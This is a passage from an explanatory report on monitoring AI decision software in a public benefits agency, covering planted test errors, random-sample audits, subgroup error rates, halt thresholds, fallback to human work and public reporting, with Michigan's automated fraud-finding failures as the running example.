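To measure *d* directly, the agency can give reviewers some files that it knows contain errors. Airports do something similar with X-ray scans. The EDPS describes software that adds images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This also helps keep screeners alert.

To test whether reviewers catch errors, a benefits agency could take a closed case, replace everything that identifies the household, and add an error the software has made before. If one file in every 100 is a test, the invented agency's reviewers will see about 80 tests a month. If they catch 48, the detection rate is 60%, give or take 11 percentage points. Each reviewer will see only about three tests a month, which is far too few to judge anyone individually.

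The measured detection rate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The method also tests only how well reviewers catch known kinds of error, because nobody can plant a kind that the agency has not yet discovered.

The EDPS checklist allows planted errors only where they do not affect individuals or harm reviewers' performance. The agency should therefore plant errors in test files and never in live cases, because a reviewer who missed one might send a real family a denial. The system should block test files from producing notices, payments or searches of other databases. A good reviewer may phone the applicant, so the number in a test file should reach a quality-control employee who can answer as the applicant.

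Someone outside the review team should keep the list of test files and remove those files from the agency's statistics and from any data used to train the software. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, and should learn the right answer to each test soon afterwards. If decisions for real applicants are overdue, the agency should suspend the tests.

### Measuring the error rate with a random sample

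To measure *e*, quality-control staff can draw files at random and decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. They then compare their answers with the AI's. If the AI was wrong in 15 of 300 files, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The sample should come from the same kind of cases used to calculate the override rate, and approvals need a separate sample.

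This method also shows how many real errors the first reviewers caught. But 15 errors are too few to estimate their detection rate reliably, so the agency also needs planted errors.

Random samples can also uncover unknown faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of files, the chance that one file escapes it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* files all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one affected file is therefore:

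1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of files, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one affected file. This chance depends much more on the number of files sampled than on the percentage of the caseload. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of logs as an example of a sampling rate, but in a county with 500 cases a month that is only 50 files, and the chance falls to about 40%.

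A fault that affects one file in 1,000 is much harder to find. A sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including an affected file, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000 files. In an agency that makes 40,000 decisions a month, such a fault still affects 40 households. The agency should therefore add smaller samples of the cases where it expects errors, such as those with handwritten pay slips or a working teenager in the home.

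The team may review a file affected by a fault in the system without recognizing the fault, because one wrong decision can look like an isolated mistake. Whenever the team finds an error it cannot explain, it should search the logs for similar errors.

### What averages and totals can reveal

An average error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the AI makes 8,000 adverse recommendations and 400 (5%) are wrong. If 800 of the 8,000 concern people who applied in a language other than English, and 120 of those 800 are wrong, the error rate is 15% for that group and about 4% for everyone else. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 people from the group, so the team should draw extra files from that group.

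The agency should do this for disability, age, language and, where it has the data, race. It should also compare detection rates and wrongful overrides by group. It can compare people by how they deal with the agency. In Michigan, a breakdown by type of correspondence could have shown whether people with 10 days to respond electronically were more likely to miss their deadline than people with 14 days to respond on paper.

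Totals can reveal a fault before anyone opens a file, as the appeals backlog and penalty fund might have done in Michigan. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend dashboards that show, for example, a surge in notices about one issue. If the invented agency normally sends 2,000 adverse notices a week, a week with 2,600 needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, such as a cluster of renewals, but the team should confirm it by reading some of the files.

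Complaints help only if the agency groups them by cause, and a lack of complaints proves little. For example, several of Michigan's letters to Kristen Mendyk came back as undeliverable. She says she learned about the fraud findings only in 2017, after the agency had collected nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. An agency should count returned letters and track the share of its adverse decisions that rest on a missing reply. If that share rises, the software may be flagging people because their addresses are out of date more often than because they are ineligible.

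The agency should check the system again with each update. It can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred closed cases, including every case that revealed an earlier fault, and examine each case where the results differ. The vendor should not see these cases in advance. If the update changes what reviewers see or the kinds of error they must catch, the agency should also repeat part of the pre-launch test with reviewers. A new income limit or a redesigned form can cause problems too, even if the software has not changed.

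### Who can stop the system, and when

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled that two Michigan agency supervisors were not liable to the last four plaintiffs because the procedures in the plaintiffs' cases had not violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023). An agency therefore cannot count on the fear of lawsuits to make managers act early. It needs written rules about who must stop the system and when.

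The EDPS checklist recommends a right to halt the system, but a mistaken halt could delay food aid for thousands of households. A reasonable compromise is to let any reviewer hold one type of adverse output until the end of the next working day. The head of quality control could extend the hold or stop the whole system. Restarting the system should require written approval from a senior official outside the project, after the monitoring team has confirmed the repair.

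The levels below are illustrative. An agency should set its own from its pre-launch results, before anyone has a reason to argue about them.

| Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|
| The same fault causes three wrongful adverse decisions | Stop that type of output the same day |
| The sample shows an error rate of 8% or more for adverse recommendations | Stop all recommendations to deny |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of planted errors | Cut workloads at once; stop the recommendations if the next month is no better |
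| Adverse notices rise by 25% without an explanation within two working days | Hold unsent notices |
| One group's error rate is confirmed at twice the overall rate | Send that group's cases to staff without a recommendation |
| The vendor installs an untested update | Return to the previous version |

A threshold should be high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If the AI's true error rate is 5%, a monthly sample of 300 will reach an 8% threshold by chance in only about 2% of months. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, there is about a 90% chance that the sample will reach the threshold in the first month.

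### Returning to human work

After a halt, staff should first hold any unsent adverse notices and keep existing benefits going where the law allows. They can then deal with the most urgent cases, such as people with no food or medicine.

A partial halt takes far fewer people than a complete one. If the invented agency keeps using the AI to recommend approvals but decides the other 8,000 cases by hand, those cases take 4,000 hours a month at 30 minutes each. Reviewers already spend about 2,667 hours on them, so the agency needs roughly 11 more people. A practice day twice a year would show whether staff can still find the forms, calculate a benefit and issue a payment without the AI.

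The agency must also ensure that the staff who take over do not keep using the faulty rule. When Michigan gave fraud decisions back to staff, a lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that staff were still applying many of the same abusive standards. He was suing the agency at the time, but the reversal rate in cases that investigators had handled makes his complaint plausible.

### Repairing past decisions and retiring the system

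Repair should begin with a halt to all collection. In January 2017, Michigan's agency cited Cahoo's alleged fraud in asking a bankruptcy court not to cancel her debt. About a month later, it issued a new decision in her fraud case. Whoever orders a halt should therefore notify the debt collectors, lawyers and tax offices as well as the people who run the software.

Michigan's review had one rule worth copying. The agency reversed any finding that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so the claimant did not have to prove anything. An agency should also correct people's records, refund what it took, and try phone calls or other contacts when letters come back. Before launch, it should make sure it has the legal power to reopen old decisions in bulk, since the governor's office in Michigan at first argued that state law prohibited this for older cases.

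Refunds may not cover all the harm. In the Michigan settlement, people who had suffered a traumatic event because of a false accusation were due substantial extra compensation, a lawyer for the class told Bridge Michigan.

Retiring a system also carries risks. Michigan closed its unemployment agency's online, phone and office services for almost a week in November 2026 while it moved records to the replacement system, MiUI. *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that people who missed the deadline to certify for benefits could do so afterwards, but faced late payments. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says the benefits side of MiUI opened on 9 November. This was more than 11 years after the automatic fraud decisions ended.

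Before a move like this, an agency should compare a random sample of transferred records with the originals, since one conversion error could affect thousands of people. It should extend any deadline that falls during the closure. It also needs to keep the old logs and a working copy of the software for as long as anyone can challenge a decision made with it.

### Reporting to the public

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend a public inventory of every AI system an agency uses or is seriously considering. Each entry should explain in plain language what the system does, why the agency chose it, and its known faults. The agency should publish the inventory in all the languages its community speaks. They also want regular performance reports that officials and the public can use to decide whether each system is still justified.

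Michigan's 2017 announcement gave the number of fraud cases reviewed, the total refunds, and separate reversal rates for cases decided by computer alone and cases that also involved an investigator. Outsiders could see from these figures that adding an investigator had not solved the problem. But the agency did not publish them until two years after it stopped the automatic decisions, following pressure from Congress and the courts.

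The state was less open about its SNAP case-reading tool. When Michigan Advance asked which programs and safeguards the department was using, a spokesperson took two days to reply and named the Google platform only later, according to the Daily Press article. With a public inventory, this information would have been available before the tool read its first case.

A useful quarterly report would include the number of decisions, the AI's error rate, the detection rate and the estimated number of errors that reached households, all broken down by group. It would also list every halt and significant fault, and state how many people the agency has repaid. If some officials worry that this would help people cheat, the agency can keep the exact rules for fraud flags private and still publish how often those flags are wrong.
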